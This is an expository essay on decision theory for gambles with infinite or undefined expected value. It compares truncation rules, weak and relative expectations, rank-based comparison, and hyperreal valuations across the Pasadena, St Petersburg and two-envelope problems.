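A game can have the same products of payoff and probability as the Pasadena game but no weak expectation. In the Arroyo game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Paul Bartha, outcome n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)) and pays n + 1 units, as a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. The products are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ..., as in the Pasadena game. But large payoffs are more common, so T(x) stays close to 1 and the game has no weak expectation. Easwaran's 2014 rule gives it a value of ln 2, or about 0.69.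 An agent that uses principal values will therefore play the Arroyo game instead of taking a sure 0.5, while one that uses weak expectations can't compare the two.

Thin tails also keep a lopsided window from changing a gamble's expected value. Extending the upper edge from M to 2M adds at most 2M times the probability of a payoff above M, which is at most 2T(M). If T(M) goes to zero as M grows, so does the added amount.

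| Payoffs counted, as M grows | Pasadena | Arroyo | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −M to M | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| −M to 2M | 0.693 | 1.040 | 0.22 |
| −2M to M | 0.693 | 0.347 | −0.22 |
| −M² to M | 0.347 | −∞ | −∞ |

An agent choosing between the Arroyo game and a sure 0.5 can reverse its preference by counting losses up to twice the size of the largest gain it counts. In the Pasadena game, no fixed ratio between the two cutoffs changes the value. The agent has to do something as extreme as counting losses up to the square of the largest gain, which includes about two losses for every gain. The value of ln 2 is therefore less arbitrary for the Pasadena game than one might conclude from Riemann's theorem, although an agent can still get a different value by choosing cutoffs this extreme.

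### From many plays to one

None of this determines what a single play is worth. Easwaran argues that someone who repeatedly pays slightly more than the weak expectation will very probably end up behind, so the weak expectation should guide each individual play as well. Sprenger and Heesen object to the words "very probably". By the weak law, the average is near ln 2 except on a set of outcomes with a small probability that never reaches zero. An agent who treats ln 2 as the value has to disregard those outcomes.

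But an agent that may disregard any sufficiently improbable set of outcomes may pick a different set. Suppose it ignores every loss in the Pasadena game from toss 22 onward, which together have a chance of about one in three million. The remaining losses have a finite total and the gains still have an infinite one, so a single play is now worth more than any finite price. If the agent instead ignores every gain from toss 21 onward, which together have a chance of about one in 1.6 million, the game becomes infinitely bad. Sprenger and Heesen make the same argument about the average of many plays. It works equally well there because the average of any fixed number of plays still has no expected value.

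A defender can answer that the agent should trim gains and losses evenly. Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes what the defender needs to prove, namely that one way of ignoring outcomes is privileged. Their reply is logically sound, but it treats all gambles alike. For the Pasadena game, trimming gains and losses at sizes in any fixed ratio gives ln 2, so the defender needs only a weak assumption about fairness between gains and losses, whereas the Arroyo game and the Cauchy distribution require the defender to assume exact symmetry.

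In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of the value of one play. Sprenger and Heesen reach a more favorable verdict for repeated play by assuming that utility has upper and lower limits and rises continuously with money. Under that assumption, agents with quite different attitudes to money will all price the average of enough Pasadena games at close to $0.69. The result applies to the average payoff, not the total, and the agents can disagree indefinitely about a single game.

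### Ignoring improbable outcomes

An agent that plays only once could ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this for the St Petersburg game in 1777. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noticed that a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying within the next day, about one in 10,000 in mortality tables, and he used that figure as the threshold. The obvious objection is that Buffon observed that people ignore such chances and concluded that they should.

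The truncated value depends a good deal on the threshold. With the usual St Petersburg prizes of 2^n, each prize that is likely enough to count adds 1, so the truncated value is the number of such prizes.

| Ignore probabilities below | Last toss counted | Value with prizes of 2^n | Value with prizes of 4^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 13 | 16,382 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 19 | 1,048,574 |
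| 1 in a billion | 29 | 29 | 1,073,741,822 |

Suppose an agent can either take a sure 25 units or play the usual game. It will take the 25 units if it ignores chances below one in a million, but play if it ignores only chances below one in a billion. With prizes of 2^n, the effect of the threshold seems modest, since making it a thousand times lower adds only ten units to the game's value. With prizes of 4^n, the same change multiplies the value by about a thousand, so the choice of threshold almost entirely determines the result.

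Unlike a growing window, a fixed threshold also changes ordinary decisions that involve no infinite sum. Suppose that an agent can gain 1 unit by accepting a one-in-two-million chance of losing 10 million. The expected value is 1 − 5, or −4, but an agent that ignores outcomes with a probability below one in a million accepts the gamble.

A worse problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely the agent describes it. Suppose the organizer of the St Petersburg game prints a random serial number between 1 and 1,000 on the winner's receipt. The number affects nothing, but "first heads on toss 10, receipt 417" is a thousand times less likely than "first heads on toss 10". With a threshold of one in a million, only the first nine tosses count, so the game is worth 9 instead of 19. An agent offered a sure 15 instead of the game would therefore play only if there were no receipts.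 If the serial numbers run to a million, every outcome falls below the threshold and the game is worth nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a shuffled deck of cards, where each of the roughly 8 × 10^67 possible arrangements is extremely improbable but one of them is certain to occur.

The agent could merge all outcomes that have the same payoff before applying the threshold. This solves the problem with the receipts, unless the prize also increases by a trillionth of a unit with each step in the serial number. Then every payoff is slightly different, no outcomes can be merged, and the value drops to 9 again.

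### Smith's thresholds and their critics

*Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (Smith 2014) gives the most developed modern defense of the view that a rational agent need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Smith starts from the norm, which everyone accepts, that an agent should ignore outcomes of probability zero. He argues that no norm that mentions an exact number can demand infinite precision, so in any actual decision there must be some small tolerance around zero, and the agent may treat any probability within it as zero.

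Smith proposes that each gamble has some threshold, which can differ from one gamble to another. This matters when small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent can press a button as often as it likes, gaining 1 unit each time at a one-in-two-million risk of death. If its threshold is always one in a million, it ignores the risk at every press, and after ten million presses its chance of being alive is below 1%. If the threshold can vary, the agent may treat the whole series as one gamble, in which death is far too likely to ignore.

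Smith's principle doesn't determine whether the St Petersburg game is worth 19 or 29. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also permits but doesn't require the agent to ignore unlikely outcomes, so an agent that ignores nothing and pays a fortune to play doesn't violate it. Requiring the agent to ignore them would take another argument, since precision is easy to achieve in a game with known odds. Smith also accepts that his method leads to limited violations of evaluative compositionality, the principle that the value of a gamble depends only on the values of its outcomes and their probabilities.

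In a 2016 reply, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs showed that Smith's principle, together with a consistency condition Smith endorses, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

A threshold also causes trouble when information arrives in stages. Take an agent that ignores chances below one in a million and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game, which it values at 19. If the first toss is heads, the ticket pays 2. If it is tails, every remaining prize becomes twice as likely, one more of them clears the threshold, and the ticket is worth 38. The average of 2 and 38 is 20, so the agent values the ticket at one unit less than the average of what it will value it at a moment later. A trader can exploit the gap:

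1. Before the toss, the trader buys the ticket for 19.50.
2. They bet 17.95 at even odds on the first toss, with the trader winning on heads.
3. If the toss is tails, the trader sells the ticket back for 37.90.

On heads, the agent ends up with 1.55 units instead of the 2 the ticket would have given it. On tails, it has the ticket again but 0.45 fewer units. It loses 0.45 units either way, although each offer looked acceptable at the time.

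The agent can avoid this inconsistency by always using the probabilities from before the first toss. After tails, it then counts only the prizes up to toss 19 and values the ticket at 36, so the average over both results of the first toss is 19, as it should be. But a newcomer who arrives after tails, with the same threshold and the same beliefs about later tosses, values the same ticket at 38, so the ticket's value would depend on when each agent started calculating probabilities.

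A softer rule gives small probabilities less weight without dropping them. One version that Lara Buchak discusses squares the probability, so a chance of 1/8 counts as 1/64. This makes the value of the ordinary St Petersburg game finite, but the value is infinite again if the prizes are 4^n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Buchak also needs to treat some probabilities as negligible.

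### Trimming both tails by probability

The serial-number trick works because the agent checks outcomes one at a time. It fails if the agent ranks all outcomes from worst to best and removes a fixed share of probability from each end, because splitting outcomes more finely doesn't change which payoffs make up, say, the best millionth of the distribution. Wilkinson notes that Smith's method truncates gambles in this way.

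Removing the best millionth from the St Petersburg game and counting it as zero leaves a value of 19.95, and removing the best billionth leaves 29.93. The receipts no longer matter, but the choice against a sure 25 still flips with the threshold. To avoid this, the agent can let the removed share shrink to zero. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the published version of his paper, calls the limit a gamble's invariant value. If v(P) is the payoff at fraction P of the way from the worst result to the best, then

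invariant value = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of ∫ v(P) dP from ε to 1 − ε

This definition agrees with the expected value and the weak expectation wherever they exist, so the Pasadena game is still worth ln 2. It also assigns a value of 0 to the coin toss between playing the St Petersburg game and paying its prizes. Adding 1 to every payoff of the coin toss moves the cut-off points along with the payoffs, so its value rises to 1.

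Wilkinson wants a rule this strong because he thinks the problem is practical. He thinks we can't rule out a model of humanity's long-term future in which the total value v has a density of the form a/(b + |v|√|v|), where a and b are positive constants. He calls this the Aquila game. Extreme results are so common in it that the average over many plays never settles on a value, and weak expectations can't rank any option that includes it. Its invariant value is 0 because the distribution is symmetric.

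That answer depends on removing equal shares of probability from the two ends. If an agent removes twice as much from the bottom as from the top, the Cauchy distribution is again worth 0.22, as it was with the window from −M to 2M. The Aquila game becomes infinitely good under this rule, and infinitely bad if the agent removes twice as much from the top instead. As the removed share shrinks to zero, the truncated value of the St Petersburg game also grows past every finite price, which was the original difficulty with that game.

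## Grouping outcomes and comparing options state by state

Truncation changes a gamble's value by leaving outcomes out. Adding outcomes in groups and then adding the subtotals can also change an agent's verdict, even when the agent counts every outcome. For example, people often value a two-stage gamble by averaging over the second stage for each result of the first, then averaging those averages. With infinitely many outcomes, two natural groupings can lead to opposite choices. An agent can avoid some of these conflicts by comparing two options directly, one state of the world at a time, but that method leads to another conflict.

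### The two-envelope problem

Someone puts an amount of money in one envelope and twice as much in another, shuffles them, and hands one to an agent, which may keep it or switch. The agent reasons that if its envelope contains x, the other is equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, an average of 1.25x. It concludes that it should switch, whatever x is. But the same reasoning would also favor switching if the agent had been given the other envelope.

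This version has a technical flaw. 2x and x/2 can be equally likely for every x only if infinitely many pairs of amounts have the same probability, and those probabilities cannot add up to 1. In *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, Norton (1998) studies a family of versions without this flaw. In one of them, the envelopes contain 2^n and 2^(n+1) units with probability (1/3)(2/3)^n, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

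Suppose the agent finds 16 units. The pair is either 8 and 16 or 16 and 32. The first is 1.5 times as likely, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the other envelope contains on average

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 32 = 17.6

If the agent finds more than 1 unit, the other envelope contains on average 1.1 times as much. If it finds 1 unit, it knows that the other envelope contains 2. The average gain from switching is therefore at least 0.2 units whatever the agent finds, so it would always pay 0.1 units to switch. Since the agent knows this in advance, it might as well pay without looking.

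Grouping the outcomes by pair gives a different answer. If the envelopes contain 16 and 32, the agent is equally likely to hold either one, so switching gains or loses 16 with equal probability. The same is true of every other pair, with different amounts, so under this grouping the expected gain from switching is zero and the agent should not pay 0.1 units to switch.

Both calculations use the same products of gain and probability. The first product is for an agent that holds 1 when the other envelope contains 2, the second is for the reverse, and the later pairs follow in order:

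1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + ...

| Outcomes grouped by | Subtotals | Total gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| the pair of amounts | 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 |
| the amount in the agent's envelope | 1/6, 1/18, 2/27, ... | +∞ |
| the amount in the other envelope | −1/6, −1/18, −2/27, ... | −∞ |

The first two groupings keep the terms in the same order. The running total goes 1/6, 0, 2/9, 0, 8/27, 0 and so on. An agent that groups by pair checks the total after every second term and finds only zeros, while one that groups by its own amount checks after the first, third and fifth terms and finds a growing gain. Grouping can't change the value of the Pasadena game if the terms stay in toss order, because the running total converges and every subsequence of it has the same limit.

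### Norton's diagnosis

Norton accepts that switching has a positive expected gain for each amount the agent might find. He also accepts that the game is symmetric, so switching unopened envelopes can't favor either player. The mistake is to infer from the first claim that switching has a positive expected gain when the amount is unknown. That gain would be the sum of the series above, which has no sum. Norton considers the total of zero as illusory as the infinite totals, and relies instead on the symmetry of the game to rule out an advantage.

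Two players who both look in their envelopes can each expect to gain by switching. If one sees 16 and the other sees 32, the first expects to gain 1.6 and the second 3.2. These expectations are consistent because the players have different information. The first averages over games in which the envelopes contain 8 and 16 or 16 and 32, and the second over games in which they contain 16 and 32 or 32 and 64.

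The same split appears when the game is repeated. Among games in which the agent finds 16, switching gains 1.6 units per game in the long run, and it also gains on average for every other amount the agent might find. But the average over all games does not converge. Norton proves that, however large a bound we choose, the average gain or loss is more likely than not to exceed it once enough games have been played.

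An agent can still gain on average if it looks in its envelope first and switches only when the amount is at or below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 512 units. For every pair up to 256 and 512, the agent switches whichever envelope it finds, so its gains and losses cancel on average. With the pair 512 and 1,024, it switches only if it finds 512. This gives it 512 extra units about once in 231 games, an average gain of 2.22 per game. Raising the limit to 524,288 increases the average gain to 39.4 per game. Each higher limit gives a better policy, but if the agent always switches, it has exactly the same chance of ending up with each amount as if it had never switched.

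The agent that groups outcomes by the amount in its own envelope does worse. It pays 0.1 units to switch unopened envelopes, applies the same reasoning to its new envelope, and pays another 0.1 to switch back. It ends up with its original envelope and 0.2 units less money.

The same problem arises without envelopes in a second game of Norton's. A casino and a player each draw marbles from an urn that starts with one white and one black. Each time they draw a black marble, they put it back and add another black one, and they stop when they draw the white. The score is the number of draws, and the lower scorer pays the higher scorer twice the square of the lower score. The casino goes first and keeps its score secret. The player's expected gain is 1 unit if the casino scored 1, 1.67 if it scored 2, and about 4 if it scored 10. It is positive for every score the casino could have, although the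 rules treat the two sides alike.

### Relative expectation

The gain from switching is a difference between two options that each have an infinite expected value. Norton proves that this is true of every such paradox in which two symmetric options have no negative payoffs. Subtracting one infinite value from another gives nothing useful, but the order of the two steps is optional. In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed subtracting first and adding afterward. The relative expectation of option A over option B is

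the sum over all states s of P(s) × (utility of A in s − utility of B in s)

If the sum is positive, A is better. When both options have finite expected values, the result is just the difference between them.

The method works well for the Altadena game, which has no expected value but pays 1 unit more than the Pasadena game in every state.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
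| Altadena | +3 | −1 | +3.67 | −3 |
| Pasadena | +2 | −2 | +2.67 | −4 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability × difference | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The bottom row adds up to 1 in any order or grouping, so an agent should pay up to 1 unit to exchange the Pasadena game for the Altadena game. A St Petersburg game with every prize raised by 1 is also better than the ordinary one by relative expectation, although both have infinite expected value.

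Another example, from Meacham, shows how much an agent loses by reducing each option to a list of products before comparing the options. The pattern continues in both directions.

| Probability | ... | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | ... | −32 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 32 | ... |
| Payoff of B | ... | −48 | −16 | −2 | 0 | 16 | ... |
| Product for A | ... | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... |
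| Product for B | ... | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | ... |

Both lists of products contain every whole number exactly once, so the lists alone don't favor either option. But A has a higher payoff than B in every state. Each state adds exactly 1 to the relative expectation of A over B, so that expectation is infinite.

Relative expectation doesn't resolve the two-envelope problem, because the state-by-state differences there are the very series that has no sum. Meacham describes three further gaps:

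- The theory can't compare the Pasadena game with a sure payoff, since subtracting a constant leaves the infinite gains and losses in place.
- It doesn't apply when the agent's choice affects the probability of the states, as it does in Newcomb's problem for an evidential decision theorist. A causal decision theorist can still use it.
- It is silent if one coin determines the Altadena payoff and another determines the Pasadena payoff. Each result of the first coin then occurs with every result of the second, and the differences have infinite totals in both directions.

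An agent that would pay almost 1 unit for the Altadena game when the games share a coin gets no guidance from the theory when they use separate coins, even though the payoffs have the same probabilities. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that the theory helps with such problems but doesn't solve them all. They suggest matching states that have equal probability, so that a first heads on toss 3 of one coin pairs with a first heads on toss 3 of the other. Meacham replies that a tiny bias in one coin would leave no equal probabilities to match, yet should hardly affect the choice.

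### Three gambles with the same distribution

The obvious repair, ignoring states and comparing only the probabilities of payoffs, conflicts with comparing gambles state by state, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. The repair would make an agent indifferent between identically distributed gambles, which seems reasonable for anyone who cares only about the payoff.

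Let Z be the payoff of a St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a separate fair coin. Gamble X pays 2Z on heads and 2 on tails. Gamble Y pays 2 on heads and 2Z on tails.

| First heads in the game on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2^n |
| X if the separate coin lands heads, Y if tails | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2^(n+1) |
| X if the separate coin lands tails, Y if heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

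X pays 2 half the time, whenever the separate coin lands tails. It pays 4 if that coin lands heads and Z is 2, which has probability 1/4, and it pays 8 with probability 1/8. These are exactly the probabilities for Z, and the same is true of Y. But one of X and Y always pays 2Z and the other always pays 2, so

X + Y − 2Z = 2

in every state. An agent that judges by distribution gives X, Y and Z the same value. Now offer it a half share in X and a half share in Y, in exchange for Z and a fee of 0.5 units. If it values each half share at half of Z, it refuses, because it would be paying a fee for something worth no more than Z. An agent that compares by state accepts, because the two half shares together always pay exactly Z + 1.

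Seidenfeld and colleagues use the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theory, in which an agent states a fair price for each gamble and must be willing to buy or sell at that price. The agent's prices are coherent if no finite set of such trades guarantees a loss. They extend the theory to gambles like Z, which the agent must be willing to buy at any finite price. Since prices add across gambles, the prices of X − Z and Y − Z must total 2. If the agent were indifferent among X, Y and Z, both prices would be 0. A coherent agent must therefore prefer at least one of X and Y to Z, although all three offer the same chances of the same payoffs.

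De Finetti's theory requires an agent to accept any finite combination of trades that it accepts one at a time. This requirement exposes an indifferent agent to a loss. If it owns X and Y, it will exchange X for the payoff Z and then Y for a second copy of Z, and end up with 2 units less in every state. An agent that considered both trades together would see the loss and refuse. It could then remain indifferent between the individual gambles, but it could no longer value a collection of gambles by adding up its members' values.

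A similar conflict can arise with finite prices. The number of tosses needed to get heads has an expected value of 2, but de Finetti's theory allows an agent to price it at 3, because no finite set of trades with bounded gambles can turn that price into a sure loss. Suppose one gamble pays the number of tosses plus 1 if a separate coin lands heads, and pays 1 if it lands tails. A second gamble swaps these payoffs. Both have the same distribution as the number of tosses, and together they always pay that number plus 2. Their prices must therefore total 5, so they can't both be 3. The agent can avoid this conflict only by pricing the number of tosses at 2, its ordinary expected value. That solution isn't available for Z, which has no finite expected value.

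Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that an agent's preferences among unbounded gambles can't depend on probabilities and utilities alone. They consider two further principles that might prevent this. The first is a continuity principle, which says that the price of a gamble is the limit of the prices of its truncated versions. It rules out the price of 3 but not the infinite price of Z. The second is an Archimedean principle, which rules out infinite prices but would force utility to be bounded once the agent can toss a coin until it lands heads. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory avoids the conflict this way, since its axioms imply bounded utility. Seidenfeld and colleagues would like a theory between Savage's and de Finetti's, but they are not satisfied with the candidate they describe.

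### Difference Minimizing Theory

Meacham takes the other side and keeps indifference between identically distributed gambles. For someone who wants only money, he argues, nothing can matter except how likely each amount is. His Difference Minimizing Theory still compares options in pairs, but it matches their payoffs by rank instead of by state. The agent lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best, as for Wilkinson's invariant value, and compares the payoffs v(P) at the same fraction P of the way along the line. The advantage of A over B is

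∫ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP from 0 to 1

This fills two of the gaps in relative expectation. The Altadena game is 1 unit better than the Pasadena game at every point on the line, whether or not the games use the same coin. The theory also handles choices that affect probabilities. In one of Meacham's examples, a friend tosses a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails if the agent bets 2 units on tails, and a fair coin if the agent bets 1 unit. The larger bet is better by 2/3 of a unit, which is also the difference between the expected values.

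Matching by rank doesn't help compare the Pasadena game with a sure payoff. Wilkinson considers this gap serious, because a theory with it also fails to rank the options when a choice changes the probability of getting a gamble without an expected value. If humanity's long-term future is such a gamble, the theory doesn't determine whether it is better to reduce the risk of extinction. Meacham fills the gap by applying Easwaran's growing window, with its test for stable tails, to the differences between the two options. The Pasadena game is then better than nothing by ln 2.

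His final rule can sometimes rank options even without a limit. He changes the signs in the Pasadena game so that the payoffs are 2, 2, 2.67, −4, −6.40, −10.67, −18.29, 32 and so on, choosing the signs to keep the running total of probability-weighted payoffs between 1 and 2. The total never converges, but it stays above 0 as the window grows, so the agent should prefer this game to nothing. If the alternative is a sure 1.5 units, the difference between the two keeps changing sign, and the theory permits either choice.

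### Objections to matching by rank

One objection concerns a double-or-nothing bet that seems obviously fair. An agent about to receive the St Petersburg payoff Z can bet it on a separate coin, getting 2Z on heads and 0 on tails. The bet is fair for any known prize. A prize of 16, for example, becomes 32 or 0 with equal probability. But before the game, accepting the bet gives a one-half chance of 0, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on. Declining gives the same chances, except that the worst payoff is 2 instead of 0. Z therefore stochastically dominates the bet, and is 1 unit better on Meacham's theory. An agent following the theory would pay 0.5 units to avoid a bet that it will consider fair whatever the prize turns out to be. As with the envelopes, the verdict depends on whether the agent groups outcomes by prize first.

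Meacham replies that replacing a payoff with a double-or-nothing bet on it is harmless only if it happens finitely many times. His opponents need some such limit too, because endless replacement can turn a sure 1 unit into a sure 0. Each time the winning payoff is replaced with another double-or-nothing bet, the chance of having anything left halves, and in the limit it falls to zero. The reply is only partly convincing, because this example replaces the same payoff repeatedly, whereas in the St Petersburg bet each prize is replaced just once. An opponent could allow any number of payoffs to be replaced once each, but reject endless chains of replacements.

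The theory also allows the average of two options to be better than either one. Suppose a second bet doubles the prize on tails and pays nothing on heads. Each bet is 1 unit worse than Z, but the average of their payoffs equals Z in every state. Meacham accepts this result and concludes that an average is guaranteed to lie between its components only when there are finitely many states.

His answer to Seidenfeld and colleagues is to reject a premise about indifference. Their argument, as he reconstructs it, goes as follows:

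1. X, Y and Z are identically distributed, so the agent has no preference among them.
2. It therefore has no preference between X − Z and nothing, or between Z − Y and nothing.
3. It therefore has no preference between X − Z and Z − Y.
4. It therefore has no preference between their difference and nothing. But that difference is X + Y − 2Z, which is a sure 2 units.

Meacham rejects step 3. An agent may have no preference between two options because they are equally good or because it can't compare them. In the second case, having no preference between A and B and between B and C doesn't imply having none between A and C. X − Z pays Z on heads and 2 − Z on tails, and its infinite expected gains and losses mean it can't be compared with getting nothing. The same is true of a coin toss between playing the St Petersburg game (Z) and paying out its prizes (−Z). Yet X − Z is better than that coin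 toss, because it pays the same on heads and 2 units more on tails.

This defense depends on some gambles being impossible to compare, but Wilkinson's invariant value does rank X − Z. It gives X − Z, whose payoffs are symmetric about 1, a value of 1 and Z − Y a value of −1, so the two values differ by 2, as they should. An agent that uses invariant values can therefore accept step 3, but it must reject step 2, because it is indifferent between X and Z yet values X − Z at 1.

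Wilkinson points out another drawback: his own extended theory and Meacham's both violate Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. He adds that no theory can keep Independence here without violating one of several other very plausible conditions.

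## Giving infinite expectations different infinite values

Meacham's theory can rank the St Petersburg game against a version with better prizes, but it only compares games in pairs and doesn't assign a value to either one. Under the usual definition, both are worth +∞. An agent that wants one number for each policy could keep that definition but use a number system with more than one infinity. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, and *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) uses the surreal numbers. In both systems, the agent's ranking can still depend on choices that the gamble doesn't determine.

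### Why one infinity is too few

These are the products of probability and payoff for the three options that tie at +∞ in Ord's example:

- half a chance of playing the St Petersburg game: 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + ...
- the ordinary game: 1 + 1 + 1 + ...
- the game with every prize doubled: 2 + 2 + 2 + ...

Arithmetic can't separate the options afterward, because ∞/2, 2 × ∞ and ∞ + 1 all equal ∞. So an agent that owns the doubled game would be willing to trade it for a 50% chance of playing the ordinary one, even though the running total for the doubled game is four times the running total for that chance at every step.

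Chen and Rubio point out that the better-known infinite numbers don't help. Infinite cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, also stay the same when 1 is added or when they are doubled. With ordinal numbers, which count positions in a sequence, the result of addition depends on the order. Adding 1 in front of an infinite ordinal changes nothing, but adding 1 after it gives a larger number.

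### Numbers made from sequences

A hyperreal number is an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The number 5 is the sequence 5, 5, 5, ..., and the infinite number ω is the sequence 1, 2, 3, .... Arithmetic works position by position, so ω/2 is 0.5, 1, 1.5, ... and ω + 1 is 2, 3, 4, .... One number is larger than another if its sequence is larger at enough positions. For example, ω is larger than 1,000 because its sequence exceeds 1,000 at every position after the thousandth. The sequence eventually exceeds any other finite number too, so ω is infinite.

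A rule called an ultrafilter determines how many positions are enough by dividing all sets of positions into large and small ones. Every ultrafilter used here obeys four conditions:

- A set that lacks only finitely many positions is large.
- A set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets share form a large set.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.

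If one sequence is greater than another from some position on, it represents the larger number under every ultrafilter. If one is greater at the odd positions and the other at the even positions, one of these two sets of positions must count as large, and the conditions on an ultrafilter allow either choice.

Ord takes the value of an infinite sum to be the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + ... the totals are 1, 2, 3, ..., so the ordinary game is worth ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth ω/2 and the doubled game is worth 2ω, so the three rank as one would expect. Where the usual sum converges, the hyperreal sum differs from it by at most an infinitesimal, an amount smaller than every positive real number, which an agent can round off. For instance, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... comes to 1 − 1/2^ω instead of 1.

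### Two values for the St Petersburg game

The running totals depend on how the agent lists the outcomes. Ord goes through the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding what each contributes. Only the powers of 2 are prizes, so most of the terms are zero.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, toss by toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Total, payoff by payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

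In the second row, the total at each position n is the integer part of log₂ n, so the game is worth L, the integer part of log₂ ω. L is infinite but far smaller than ω. Ord warns in a footnote that a different arrangement may give an incompatible answer.

Now the agent chooses between the game and a 50% chance of a prize worth ω, such as one unit of utility every year forever. That chance is worth ω/2.

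- Toss by toss, the game is worth ω, so the agent plays it.
- Payoff by payoff, the game is worth L. The sequence for ω/2 is ahead of the sequence for L from position 5 on, so the agent takes the half chance.

Both results hold whichever ultrafilter we choose, so the choice of ultrafilter doesn't resolve the conflict. A small adjustment wouldn't resolve it either. Under the second count, the agent would prefer even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the prize to the game, because n/10¹² exceeds log₂ n for all n above about 45 trillion.

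The counts differ because a hyperreal sum is in effect cut off at an infinite point. If we add toss by toss, the sum stops at toss ω, where the prize would be 2^ω. If we add payoff by payoff, it stops at a prize of about ω, which belongs to toss log₂ ω. These stopping points include different numbers of tosses, as the finite cutoffs for large payoffs do.

Counting by payoff has another awkward result. If every prize doubles, each one contributes 2, but the prizes lie further along the list, so one fewer comes before any given stopping point. The doubled game is worth 2L − 2, not 2L. Ord concedes that his method can't cleanly show that doubling every payoff doubles the value. He suggests ranking the outcomes from worst to best and integrating the payoff over probability, as Wilkinson does. Stopping the integral at a probability of 1 − 1/ω, in line with Ord's rule for integrals that diverge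 at a point, gives the game a value R between L and L + 1.

| Method | Half a chance of playing | The game | Prizes doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| toss by toss | ω/2 | ω | 2ω |
| payoff by payoff | L/2 | L | 2L − 2 |
| ranked by payoff | R/2 − 1/2 | R | 2R |

Ranking gives the doubled game the right value but values the half chance half a unit too low, because the same cut at the top removes one more of its prizes. All three methods put the options in the right order, but the errors matter to an agent that calculates the value of a half chance by halving the value of the game. That agent can get a different answer by listing the outcomes of the half chance directly.

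### When the ultrafilter decides

Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and a player gains n × 2^n units if this happens on toss n and n is odd, but loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The game is worth ω/2 + 1/2 if the set of odd positions is large under the chosen ultrafilter, and −ω/2 if the set of even positions is large. An agent using the first kind of ultrafilter would give up any finite amount to play, and one using the second kind would give up any finite amount to avoid playing.

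A designer can't settle the matter by writing a particular ultrafilter into the agent's objective, because no finite description picks one out. The proof that ultrafilters of this kind exist uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that a selection exists without providing a way to make it. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015), which considers hyperreal numbers for games whose payoffs are probability distributions, concludes that this makes arbitrary hyperreal arithmetic impossible in practice. Ord accepts only the claims that hold on every ultrafilter, so on his view the game above is definitely infinite in size, but it is indeterminate whether it is better or worse than nothing. Adding 7 to one of its products still raises its value by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter.

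Ord also considers averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them contain the set of odd positions, the average value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is 1/4, which several older methods for divergent series also assign to it. The alternating St Petersburg game, with products −1 + 1 − 1 + ..., is worth −1 or 0 depending on the ultrafilter, and the average is −1/2, the value Goodsell derives from symmetry. But Ord says a suitable average over all ultrafilters is difficult to define, and he leaves the idea as a possibility.

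The ultrafilter can matter even when one game is better in every state. Suppose each St Petersburg prize is raised by 1, to 3, 5, 9 and so on, and expectations are counted payoff by payoff. At position 8, the ordinary game's total is 3, from the prizes 2, 4 and 8. The improved game's total is only 2.75, because its third prize, 9, is not yet counted. At position 9, the totals are 3 and 3.875. If the powers of 2 form a large set, the improved game is worth slightly less than the ordinary one. On any other ultrafilter, it is worth almost exactly 1 more. Counting toss by toss avoids this problem because each original prize and its raised version are counted at the same toss.

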